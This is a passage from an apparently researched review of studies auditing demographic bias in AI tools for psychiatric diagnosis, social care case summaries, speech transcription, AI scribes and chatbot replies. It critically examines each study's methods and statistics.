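Black patients had higher odds of a depression diagnosis in all ten configurations, with odds ratios from 2.69 to 11.72. Income had a smaller effect. Low-income patients received a depression diagnosis 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.4% for high-income patients.

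The study's abstract describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis. This is wrong, because the rates were 62% and 24.8%, a ratio of 2.5. For Latine patients the ratio is 2.9, not nine. An odds ratio multiplies odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and its effect on the probability depends on the starting rate. If White patients receive a diagnosis 10% of the time, the odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111, and multiplying by 6.09 gives 0.677. That is a probability of 0.677 ÷ 1.677, or about 40%, which makes the diagnosis four times as likely.

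| Probability in the reference group | Probability after an odds ratio of 6.09 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.1 |
| 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 67% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 86% | 1.7 |

The study's percentages give an odds ratio of 4.9, while its regression gives 6.09. The regression compares patients within one LLM who are alike in their other traits, whereas the percentages pool all the patients and LLMs. Suppose one LLM diagnoses depression in 10% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and another does so in 50% and 90%. The odds ratio is 9 for each LLM, but averaging their rates gives 30% and 70%, which is an odds ratio of 5.4. Both figures are valid, but the percentages are more useful to a service because they show how many people's diagnoses would change.

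Strangely, White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 outputs. White men must therefore have received one about half the time, so the 24.8% average for White patients describes neither group. In a second regression, which let the effect of race differ by gender, Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had (odds ratio 0.48). The higher rate of depression diagnoses among Black patients thus came entirely from Black women, who must have received the diagnosis in at least 74% of their ambiguous cases.

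No obvious stereotype would produce this result, since McCalla and colleagues cite research in which clinicians diagnose depression more readily in women than in men. Several of the ten models diagnosed depression in more than half of the ambiguous cases, so an auditor who finds a count of zero across all ten should check that the clinical text was identical for every group. McCalla and colleagues state that it was, and they have published the full set of vignettes, so other researchers can check. Without such a check, the size of the racial gap is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (5.13 to 7.24) suggests.

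### Treatment plans, extra diagnoses and referrals

Identity can also affect what a model recommends after making a diagnosis. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama, on ten psychiatric cases. Each case had one version that gave no race, one that implied it, and one that stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the versions and scored the 120 outputs for bias.

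*Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports little bias in the diagnoses, most of which scored 1.5 or below on a scale from 0 to 3. The treatment plans changed more, and the models often proposed worse treatment when the prompt stated or implied the patient's race. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. The cases covered schizophrenia, depression, anxiety, eating disorders and ADHD. Lutton (2025) reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that the schizophrenia cases showed the most bias.

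Ten cases is a very small sample. Each model also produced only one output for each version of a case, so the raters couldn't tell an effect of race from a change that would have appeared anyway on a second run. The contrast between diagnosis and treatment is still plausible, because a case written to illustrate a particular disorder may make the diagnosis clear but leave much doubt about treatment.

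A larger audit found bias in the diagnoses that a model added to the correct one. Pendse et al. took 97 psychiatric training cases and changed names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. They tested six models, then examined GPT-4o, the most accurate, more closely. It gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Its accuracy was higher for women and lower for non-binary people but didn't differ significantly by race, so an audit that measured only accuracy by race would have missed the bias in the added diagnoses.

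But in 70.3% of cases GPT-4o also gave diagnoses that weren't in the answer key. It diagnosed "cultural bereavement" and antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour, and it used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men. If a label appeared only a handful of times across the 39 versions of 97 cases, its absence among White patients could be due to chance.

The largest body of evidence on referrals comes from emergency medicine. Omar and colleagues, in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varying the patient's race, gender, sexuality, income or housing, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to send patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. The models offered high-income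 patients advanced scans more often.

Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as saying that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports six to seven times more often than for other groups, which is a different claim. If a model recommends too many assessments for everyone, one group can get six times as many as it needs without getting six times as many as other people.

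Later audits have found effects in both directions. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* covered ten models and 136,000 responses, and found that patients labeled as Black transgender women had 1.5 times the control group's odds of a recommendation for mental health assessment. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran 100 invented cases through 12 models and found that the same label lowered the referral rate by 12.2 percentage points. Labeling patients as homeless and Black also raised the odds in the first audit and lowered the rate in the second. A needless referral may encourage doctors to attribute a physical illness to the patient's mind, and a missed referral may leave real distress untreated.

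### Why ambiguous cases shift most

Tessler and colleagues found the largest differences when the diagnosis was uncertain, and smaller ones when the vignette contained clearer diagnostic information. McCalla and colleagues saw the same contrast between their clear and ambiguous cases. An audit outside medicine suggests the pattern is more general.

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of calls to the police and asked them to assign each call one of five priority levels. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. The two calls in a pair differed in one detail, such as whether the suspect wore Islamic dress, whether the caller described him as Black, or whether the person involved was a man or a woman. They told the models to consider only the incident itself. Each model rated each version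 30 times.

Six pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. Changing the identity in these moved the average priority by 0.015 of a level. The other nine pairs described more ambiguous situations, including an abandoned bag and a man loitering near a monument, and their average shift was 0.207 of a level. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these ambiguous calls.

This supports the idea that identity can affect the output when a call is ambiguous, but only weakly. Guey and colleagues describe the division into clear and ambiguous calls after noting which pairs showed almost no shift, so the same results both suggested the idea and were used to support it. Ambiguity also did not guarantee a shift, since describing a bicycle thief as Black made no significant difference in either language.

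The shifts didn't follow a simple stereotype either. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the average priority when he had left a bag on the subway, but lowered it when he was loitering near the monument. In English, a caller who reported being followed home got a lower average priority after describing the man as Black. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the reverse was true for race. An agency that tested a model only in English would have underestimated how much gender affected its Mandarin calls.

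Identity changes diagnoses more in ambiguous cases partly because of the arithmetic of odds. If a patient's identity multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by 6.09, a case at 50% moves to 86%, but a case at 0.1% moves only to 0.6%, a change that an auditor who runs a few hundred vignettes could easily miss. Near-unanimous answers in clear cases therefore don't prove that identity has no influence, because the symptoms may outweigh it. An audit made up of textbook cases will tend to find a model fair even if the model's answers shift with identity in uncertain cases, where a clinician would most want a second opinion.

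### Clinicians on the same cases

A biased model could still do better than the people who do the job now. McCalla and colleagues didn't test any clinicians, but Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave the same vignettes to 232 mental health professionals and four models in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*. They varied the patient's history of trauma. Clinicians sometimes let a past trauma overshadow the problem a patient came in with, and diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when the symptoms suggest a different diagnosis.

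One vignette described obsessive-compulsive disorder and the other substance abuse. Some versions added a serious car accident or a sexual assault, always after the main symptoms had begun. No version contained enough evidence to diagnose PTSD. Each professional read two vignettes. In January 2025, the researchers ran every set of vignettes 20 times on each model.

When they had to choose one diagnosis, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose correctly every time. Llama was right in only 62.5% of its answers on the obsessive-compulsive case. Its wrong answers were all PTSD, and all came from versions with a sexual assault. Taken together, the models chose the right diagnosis and treatment significantly more often than the professionals in the obsessive-compulsive case, and in the substance abuse case when it involved a sexual assault.

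The models still showed the bias when they rated how likely each diagnosis was, from 1 to 7. Their average ratings for PTSD were between 1.0 and 1.5 in cases without trauma, and between 5.1 and 6.2 in cases with a sexual assault. Wislocki and colleagues count any rise as bias, which is rather strict, because PTSD requires a trauma and some rise is reasonable. But a rise of four or five points is hard to justify in cases that lacked the symptoms.

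These ratings also show that the answer format can affect an audit's results. McCalla and colleagues warn that forcing a model to name one diagnosis may exaggerate bias when two diagnoses are close. In the trauma study, the forced choice concealed bias because the correct diagnosis was still rated above PTSD even as the rating for PTSD rose.

Twenty runs of one model are much more alike than 20 clinicians, so the statistical tests comparing models with professionals overstate how much independent evidence there is. The study also varied trauma, not race, so it gives some reason to expect models to do better than clinicians on this kind of bias, but no evidence that they do better on racial bias.

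### Noise that can pass for bias

An auditor who ignores how much a model's answers vary from run to run may mistake that variation for unequal treatment. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score 50 invented patients for their risk of hospitalisation. Each profile began with 15 features that the researchers treated as relevant, such as diagnosis and age. They then added up to 50 others, five at a time, such as the patient's favourite colour and whether they liked chocolate. They ran every version five times, averaged the scores and measured how far the average moved from the original in either direction.

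The models used some of the irrelevant details to assess risk and gave reasons for doing so. In one answer, a model rated a patient's risk lower because the patient picked up litter, citing "healthy lifestyle choices". In another, the risk was rated lower because the patient was bilingual. Such details could lead to different scores for different social groups even if the model isn't told which group a patient belongs to. The scores moved significantly more as details accumulated in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt wording, by the study's corrected threshold. A prompt that demanded formal logic tended to make the scores less stable.

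However, Panda and colleagues measured movement in a way that counts noise as a shift. If a model's score for one patient varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the added details have no influence, two averages of five runs will still differ by about 2.5 points on average. Since the measure ignores direction, these differences can't cancel out across patients, and the audit would attribute a 2.5-point shift to details such as liking chocolate. This false effect would appear in full with the first batch of details, because only the original profile has zero movement by definition. The largest jump in the study did come with the first five details. But constant noise can't explain why the movement then kept growing in some models, so at least part of the finding may be real.

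An audit that varied race instead of chocolate and measured the shifts in the same way would find "bias" even in a model whose answers did not depend on race. One remedy is to keep the direction of each difference, so that noise averages out. Another is to measure the noise floor, the share of answers that change when the auditor runs an identical prompt again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research on a clinical AI agent whose action changed in 8.7% of such repeats. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs.

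Random variation between runs is far too small to explain the eating-disorder result. Diagnoses changed in 2.5% of the repeated runs, while the rate of depression diagnoses differed by 37 percentage points between Black and White patients. The four-model study of treatment plans had no repeated runs, so readers can't make the same comparison.

### What an invented identity leaves out

The test puts the label "Identifies as Black" at the top of a vignette and keeps the wording of the symptoms the same, so it can't detect the kind of failure that Rai and colleagues found in people's own writing.

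An explicit label may also prompt a guarded answer, because developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex. Names are a subtler cue, but the result can depend on which name is chosen. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and one model, Gemma 3, rated the pain of a patient called Greg Baker slightly lower than anyone else's. If he had been the only White man in the test, the model would have appeared to rate every other group's pain higher. The difference almost disappeared when the other groups were compared with the second White man, Todd Walsh.

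Invented cases also lack the contradictions and missing information of a real assessment, and researchers decide how many will be ambiguous. McCalla and colleagues made half of theirs ambiguous, so estimating the number of misdiagnosed clients from the 37-point gap would require knowing how many real cases are that uncertain. Most of these audits also rely on a single prompt and a short reply. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar's team planned to simulate multistep clinical conversations.

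A change of diagnosis may sometimes be correct, even when only the client's identity has changed. In their audit of emergency triage, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) assume that a patient's priority should not depend on sex or race, because the triage guidelines contain no such rule, but they concede that sex in particular may justify different decisions. The same can apply to diagnosis. If depression were much more common in one group, a clinician would be right to lean towards it when the symptoms could indicate either depression or another disorder. Base rates matter most in ambiguous cases, which is where the models' answers shifted, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether it reflects prejudice or sound reasoning.

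The size of the shift is more informative. To justify an odds ratio of 6.09, the odds of depression would have to be about six times as high for Black patients with these symptoms as for White ones. In the national survey that Keough used, Black adults scored only 0.33 points higher on a 24-point depression scale. The survey covers the general population, so it is only a rough guide, but the difference it found is nowhere near sixfold. The models also diagnosed anorexia more often in men (29.8%) than in women (17.5%), whereas base rates would favor the opposite pattern because the typical patient with that diagnosis is female.

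Finally, audit results can become outdated as models change. Anthropic had retired both Claude versions in the eating-disorder study before McCalla and colleagues could include them in the temperature check. The audit covered models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but left out GPT-5, which was already available when the team began to collect answers. A service that uses a newer model can't assume that the results still apply.

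Young and Matthews tested newer models in November 2026 and found no detectable disadvantage for minority or female patients. They asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to assess pain and decide on opioids in up to 56 invented cases. Each patient was a man or a woman from one of four racial groups, and the researchers compared every group with White men. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the same prompt did, but by a median of only half a percentage point.

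The results for opioids are less precise and can't rule out differences of several percentage points. Six differences passed the Holm correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients, who received higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids. The study wasn't preregistered, so the researchers could have chosen parts of the analysis after seeing some results.

The choice of model and its settings made far more difference. For White men in the clinician-written cases, the share of answers that recommended the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points less often than a fuller-precision copy from a commercial provider. The two copies also ran on different software, so the cause is uncertain, but an audit of one copy doesn't cover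 the other.

Newer models may no longer have the bias that older ones showed, but the dispatch audit is evidence against this simple explanation, because it included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and still found shifts in ambiguous calls. The pain cases may simply have been less ambiguous. In the clinician-written cases, differences between cases accounted for at least 79% of the variation in each configuration's pain ratings. Running McCalla and colleagues' published vignettes on the models from the pain audit would help distinguish between the two explanations.

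## Experiments that change only the client's identity in notes and case records

Social workers use AI mainly for writing, so audits of diagnoses cover little of what they do with it. An auditor can still run a counterfactual test by giving a model two copies of a case record that differ only in the client's gender and comparing the summaries. This is harder than checking whether two diagnoses match, because two summaries of one record nearly always differ, even when the auditor submits the same text twice. Most of these differences are harmless. The harmful ones may be omitted facts, which nobody can spot by reading the summary alone.

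Auditors look for two kinds of difference. In inclusion bias, the model keeps different facts for one group than for another. In linguistic bias, it keeps the same facts but words them differently. Suppose a record says that a client fell twice in March, can't wash without help and has a daughter who visits on Sundays. If the model's summary mentions the falls when the client is a man but omits them when the client is a woman, that difference would be inclusion bias. If both summaries include all three facts, but one says the man "can't wash without help" and the other says the woman "needs some help washing", that difference would be linguistic bias.

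| Version | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fell twice in March. Cannot wash without help. | |
| Woman, inclusion bias | Cannot wash without help. Daughter visits on Sundays. | The falls are missing |
| Woman, linguistic bias | Had a couple of falls in March and washes with support. | Same facts, milder wording |

One pair like this proves little, because on another run the model might produce the same difference with the genders reversed. Differences that follow gender across many records are evidence of bias. A social worker who checks the summary against the record can catch the missing falls, but the milder wording is harder to catch because it states nothing false.

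### Swapping the gender in 617 care records

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, looked for both kinds of bias in real records from a London local authority. The records covered 3,046 older people receiving care between 2010 and 2020, and each included a social worker's description of the person's needs. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed duplicates and cases that would make no sense with the gender changed.

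Meta's Llama 3 then copied each text, correcting only spelling and punctuation, and rewrote the copy with the gender swapped. Rickman compared the two versions sentence by sentence and discarded any pair whose word counts didn't match. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men.

Four models summarised both versions of every text. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, while BART and T5, from 2019, served as benchmarks. Each model ran at six maximum-length settings, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616, and press accounts repeated the error.

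Both versions of a record keep the social worker's wording and differ only in the client's gender, so a difference between the summaries comes from the model rather than from any difference in how social workers describe men and women.

Rickman measured the differences in three ways. The first was sentiment, or how positive a text is. Rickman tested three ready-made sentiment models on the original pairs before using them on the summaries, and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the same text differently. Without that check, Rickman could have mistaken the model's bias for bias in the summaries.

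The second measure counted words on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language, such as "dirty" or "rude". The third counted every dictionary word separately and fitted a regression for each:

log(expected count of the word) = record + maximum length + gender

The "record" term adjusts for some people's records giving more occasion to use a word than others. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, the gender coefficient is 0.30, which means the word appeared about 1.35 times (*e*^0.30) as often for men as for women. Rickman tested thousands of words and reported a word only if it was significant both in the regression and in a second test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

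### Women's needs in Gemma's summaries

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries of the male versions and 3,702 of the female versions. Some of the words it used more for one gender were these:

| Word | Uses for men | Uses for women | Per 100 summaries (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| disabled | 18 | 1 | 0.5, 0.03 |
| unable | 373 | 276 | 10.1, 7.5 |
| complex | 167 | 105 | 4.5, 2.8 |
| despite | 478 | 753 | 12.9, 20.3 |
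| text | 2,726 | 5,042 | 74, 136 |

The word "text" appeared more often in women's summaries because Gemma more often opened them by saying what the text described, whereas it more often opened men's by saying what the man needed. "Despite" appeared in sentences about women who were coping in spite of their impairments. These are mostly differences in wording.

Gemma also left out details. In one matched pair, the client had gone into hospital after a fall. The man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Across all its summaries, Gemma used 4.7% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8.1% more about mental health.

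The average gap is small. Men's summaries contained 674 more physical-health words in total, or about one extra word for every five or six summaries. The 18 uses of "disabled" may come from only a few people's records, since Gemma summarised each record six times. The differences would probably not matter for most women, but they could matter a great deal for a woman whose summary left out her diagnoses.

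By both remaining measures, Gemma was more positive about women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more positive summary could lead to a client receiving fewer hours of support. An auditor who looked only at sentiment might mistake the difference for a bias in women's favour.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, and its totals for men and women were within 1.3% of each other on each of the four themes. The older models gave mixed results. BART, for example, ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" that it left out of the matching man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is not a significant difference. A test of average differences will miss the harm from one such sentence, which Rickman points out could by itself influence whoever decides on the woman's care.

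### Omission, not invention

If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model may have left it out of the woman's or made it up for the man. Rickman therefore searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and checked whether each one was in the original record. In 1,599,264 checks, Rickman found 18 cases of an invented term, 11 in women's summaries and 7 in men's.

The 1.6 million figure makes invention look rarer than it was, because it includes terms that were in the record and couldn't have been invented. A fairer rate is 18 inventions in 29,616 summaries, or about one in 1,600. Eighteen is still far too few to explain Gemma's gap of 674 physical-health words, so omission must account for nearly all of the missing diagnoses.

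The check covered diagnoses but not judgements, such as Gemma's description of a medical history as "complex". The model may have added that word to men's summaries as well as dropping it from women's. Either way, two people with the same history would seem to have different levels of need.

### How far the result reaches

The word counts are stronger evidence than the sentiment scores, since the two sentiment measures barely agreed. Longer summaries scored as more positive on one and more negative on the other. But the theme count results look more certain than they are, because Rickman's significance test treats every word as a separate observation, although the words come from repeated summaries of the same 617 records.

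Random variation is another possible explanation, because the models ran at their default settings and would not give the same summary twice. The study did not include repeated runs at the same length to measure this variation. Llama 3 is a rough control, however, because it summarised the same records and showed no gap on the same tests. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial case notes, with similar results for both models.

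The use of Llama 3 to prepare the records is more of a problem. Every model read text that Llama 3 had copied or rewritten, which may have suited Llama 3 better than the others. The preparation is unlikely to have caused Gemma's gap, because the two versions of each record used the theme words equally often, but it makes the absence of a gap in Llama 3's results slightly less convincing.

Part of the gap might also be a side effect of how Gemma opened its summaries, though the effect on the client would be the same. A summary that starts by saying what the text describes has less room for the client's health. If this were the main cause, the shortest summaries should show the largest gap. Rickman found no sign that the gender difference in sentiment depended on length, but that test didn't cover the health words.

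The cases that Rickman excluded, such as those involving domestic violence, also matter because gender can affect what care a person needs. Good summaries of these cases might differ between men and women, so a test that treats every difference as bias can't assess such summaries. The 500-word limit also excluded long case histories, where a model has to leave out much more.

The study also did not observe any decisions about care. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a face-to-face assessment to cancel out the effect of a biased summary. That view is reasonable but untested. Researchers could test this directly by giving social workers one summary from each pair, chosen at random, and asking how much support they would offer.

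The study tested small models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it on current ones, even though the code and the artificial notes are public. LSE says it is unclear which models councils use, so the results can't be applied to any particular product. Young and Matthews found little bias when newer models rated pain, but a rating on a ten-point scale doesn't show which facts a model would leave out of a page of text. The most useful result for a council is probably that only one of Gemma and Llama 3 showed the bias, although the two models came out in the same year and are about the same size. A council therefore can't infer how its own tool behaves from a test of another.

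### Errors in the transcript

Rickman's models started from typed records, but an AI scribe starts from a recording, which speech recognition software turns into a transcript with each speaker labelled. If the software transcribes a client's speech poorly, the client is at a disadvantage before the LLM receives the transcript. A test that swaps the gender in a typed record can't detect this disadvantage.

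The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate, which compares the transcript with a careful one made by a person:

Word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) applied it to nurses' home visits in New York. They compared 475 utterances from five Black patients with 385 from five White patients.

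| System | Median error rate, Black patients | Median error rate, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon, medical version | 54% | 37% |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 75% | 72% |

Whisper's small gap could be due to chance, and it hardly counts in the system's favour because Whisper's transcripts were poor for everyone. With only ten speakers, one or two people with unclear speech could also account for much of the gap in Amazon's results. But the direction of the gap fits an earlier study of commercial systems, cited by Zolnoori and colleagues, in which the error rate for African American speakers was nearly double that for white speakers.

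Error rates were highest for short answers. Amazon's general version averaged 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than eleven, mainly because it attributed short replies to the wrong speaker. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites similar problems with replies such as "Mmm" and "Okay" in phone and video calls. In a needs assessment or a depression questionnaire, a client's whole answer may be "no" or "sometimes".

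Speech recognition has improved a lot overall, but not equally for all accents. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. The gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. Some systems did much worse than their predecessors on a minority accent, with error rates up to 65 percentage points higher. An update that improves an AI scribe for most clients could therefore make it worse for some, and a council that had tested only the old version wouldn't know.

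The most detailed recent evidence on British accents comes from Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. They used a version of Whisper to transcribe about five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, some with Punjabi as a family language. The recordings were clear and had one speaker at a time, which should have made transcription easy, but errors still affected about 10% of the transcript. The study had no speakers with a standard accent, so it can't show how much of this was due to accent. An earlier study by Harrington found worse transcripts for speakers from West Yorkshire than for speakers of standard southern English.

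Most of the 1,341 errors were substitutions, where the software wrote something other than what the man had said. Harrington and colleagues judged each substitution in context and found that 26.5% made sense and sounded like the original but meant something else. That is roughly 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech, or three a minute. In one, a man said he did look at something, and the software wrote that he didn't.

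A reviewer is unlikely to notice such an error without going back to the recording, and may miss it even then, because reading a transcript influences what people hear. Harrington and colleagues had years of phonetic training and still missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. The software also didn't flag uncertain passages. It supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers couldn't make out, and elsewhere it omitted eleven seconds of speech without marking the gap.

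There is less evidence on speech impairments. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that general-purpose systems must be specially adapted before they work reliably for people with atypical speech. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites an argument that errors affect people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents more than others. Many clients of mental health and social services belong to at least one of these groups.

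### From the transcript to the note

The word error rate can't predict how badly transcription errors will distort a note, because it counts all errors equally. Adding "not" to "I was at home" gives an error rate of 25%, and so does leaving out "at", though only the first reverses the meaning. In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a patient denied nausea and said they had been "feeling fine". The software wrote "sitting fine", which a clinician judged to have the same meaning. Two groups can therefore have the same error rate even when the errors do more harm to one of them.

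To find out how an error affects the note, an auditor can change only the conversation given to the tool. *Beyond WER* (2026) does this with sound. It runs the same dialogue through a scribe with clean audio and again with added noise, keeping the LLM and its instructions fixed. In one case, a patient described an ache in the ankle. The transcript of the noisy audio later included a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. Errors like these can put symptoms and medication in the note that nobody mentioned.

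In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five medical appointments between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. They changed the words by having the interpreter make 20 deliberate mistakes, then ran the recordings through two commercial AI scribes.

| Source of the mistranslated words | Reached the note, scribe A | Reached the note, scribe B |
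|---|---|---|
| Patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The scribes could in principle have corrected every interpreting mistake, because the recordings contained the original words as well as the translation. Scribe A sometimes did, as when it included a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. But when the interpreter left out a patient's statement in Spanish that their hearing was poor, scribe A wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". This false denial is worse than an omission, because a clinician who reads it has a reason not to ask about the patient's hearing.

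Twenty scripted mistakes are too few to give a reliable rate. Because Rabotin and colleagues saw only the finished notes, they couldn't tell whether a scribe had transcribed the Spanish incorrectly or had transcribed it correctly and then used the interpreter's English instead. Still, the contrast between patients and clinicians is large enough to take seriously. Clinicians know what they said and can correct the record of it, but they depend on the interpreter for what the patient said.

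The same method could test for bias by accent. Speakers with different accents would read the same script aloud, the AI scribe would write a note for each, and the auditor would check whether the notes omitted facts more often for some speakers than for others. This would test the whole process from speech to finished note, whereas studies of speech recognition stop at the transcript and Rickman's study starts with text. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of AI scribes have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments, so they would provide little evidence about the clients most at risk.

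### The bias evaluation of Magic Notes

Such a test would benefit many users of Magic Notes, a scribe common in English councils. Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care* reports that 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations use it. Beam, the social enterprise that makes the tool, says it has passed an evaluation for bias, but does not appear to have published the evaluation. Councils therefore can't judge what the pass means, because they don't know which groups Beam compared, whether the test started from speech or text, or how large a difference would have counted as a failure.

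The public evaluations address other questions. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an Alan Turing Institute evaluation based on usage data and feedback from 91 staff in three councils. Staff thought the tool improved their work with clients, but found inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions in the summaries. A practitioner who wasn't a native English speaker praised it, which is encouraging for staff but doesn't show how well the tool recognises clients' speech. Beam's *From paperwork to people* publicises an independent evaluation in Kent that looked at paperwork and the quality of conversations. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports the views of members of the public. None of these methods would detect a gap like Gemma's, because each summary can seem acceptable to the person who reads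 it.

Lyssn, a company whose AI assesses counselling sessions, announced the release of its 2024 bias report in *Addressing Bias in AI*, so publishing such reports is clearly possible. A council could also do some testing of its own. According to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a public record of how the council uses the tool, staff can download the transcript and the summary. Comparing the two would show which facts the tool leaves out for which clients. But differences between real clients' summaries might reflect real differences in need, so the council would still have to record scripted conversations in which only the speaker changes.

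## Ratings of chatbot replies to people seeking help

Auditors collect or write requests for help, send them to a model, and have clinicians, clients or another model rate the replies. They then check whether the ratings differ depending on who was asking. They use ratings because a chatbot's reply to someone in distress has no original to check it against, whereas a council can compare an AI scribe's note with the recording. Good therapists would also answer the same message in different ways.

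Posts from online forums are a common source of requests because they show how people write about distress, but they rarely mention race. Haider, Gorti and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Equity in LLMs*, had a model tag 3,626 posts about stress and wellbeing, and it marked only 13 references to White people and four to Black people. An auditor can infer the writer's identity from clues, but the groups will then also differ in what they write about. Alternatively, the auditor can add a sentence such as "I'm Black" to a post that doesn't mention identity. This keeps everything else the same, but it can't capture differences in how people write, which is also a limitation of the labels on invented psychiatric cases.

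### The GPT-4 empathy audit

The approach goes back to *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), which collected 12,513 posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit, along with other users' replies. Two clinical psychologists read 50 of the posts, each with a reply from either a person or GPT-4, without knowing which. They rated three parts of empathy as absent, weak or strong: warmth, understanding of the person's experience, and interest in exploring it. They also rated how far the reply encouraged positive change, on a five-point scale.

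The paper reports that GPT-4 was 48% better at encouraging positive change than human peers, who were other forum users, not therapists. That figure matches the scores of one psychologist, who gave GPT-4 an average of 3.08 and the human replies 2.08. The other psychologist's averages were 3.13 and 2.31, which puts GPT-4 about 35% higher. The scale rates what a reply is meant to do, so the scores can't show whether anyone changed.

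To compare groups, Gabriel and colleagues needed to score far more replies than two psychologists could read, so they trained small language models to rate empathy. They also used GPT-4 to infer each poster's race, age and gender from clues in the post, such as a mention of knotless braids. A team member checked 100 posts and agreed with GPT-4's label for race in 94% of them.

GPT-4's replies to posters it inferred to be Black scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy than its replies to posters whose race it couldn't infer, though the paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 15%. The gap was 5% to 17% for Asian posters. Replies from human peers showed a similar pattern, with average scores of 0.447 for Black posters, 0.439 for Asian posters and 0.503 for White posters.

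The team also ran a counterfactual test on 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity, adding either a stated cue ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or an implied one, such as a mention of "my natural hair". GPT-4's average empathy score was 0.53 for the unaltered posts and ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across the added cues. Overall, it was no lower for Black men and women than for White men and women.

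The clear racial gap appeared only when the posts came from different people. It may have come from what Black posters wrote about or how they wrote, rather than from GPT-4's prediction of their race. In that case, Black posters would still have received less empathetic replies, but telling GPT-4 to ignore race would probably not help. When Gabriel and colleagues gave GPT-4 that instruction, a significant gap remained. Of the five prompts they tested, only the one telling the model to take race, gender and age into account produced no significant difference. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only 47 of the posts came from people GPT-4 classified as White, and the same prompt didn't remove the gap in GPT-3.5.

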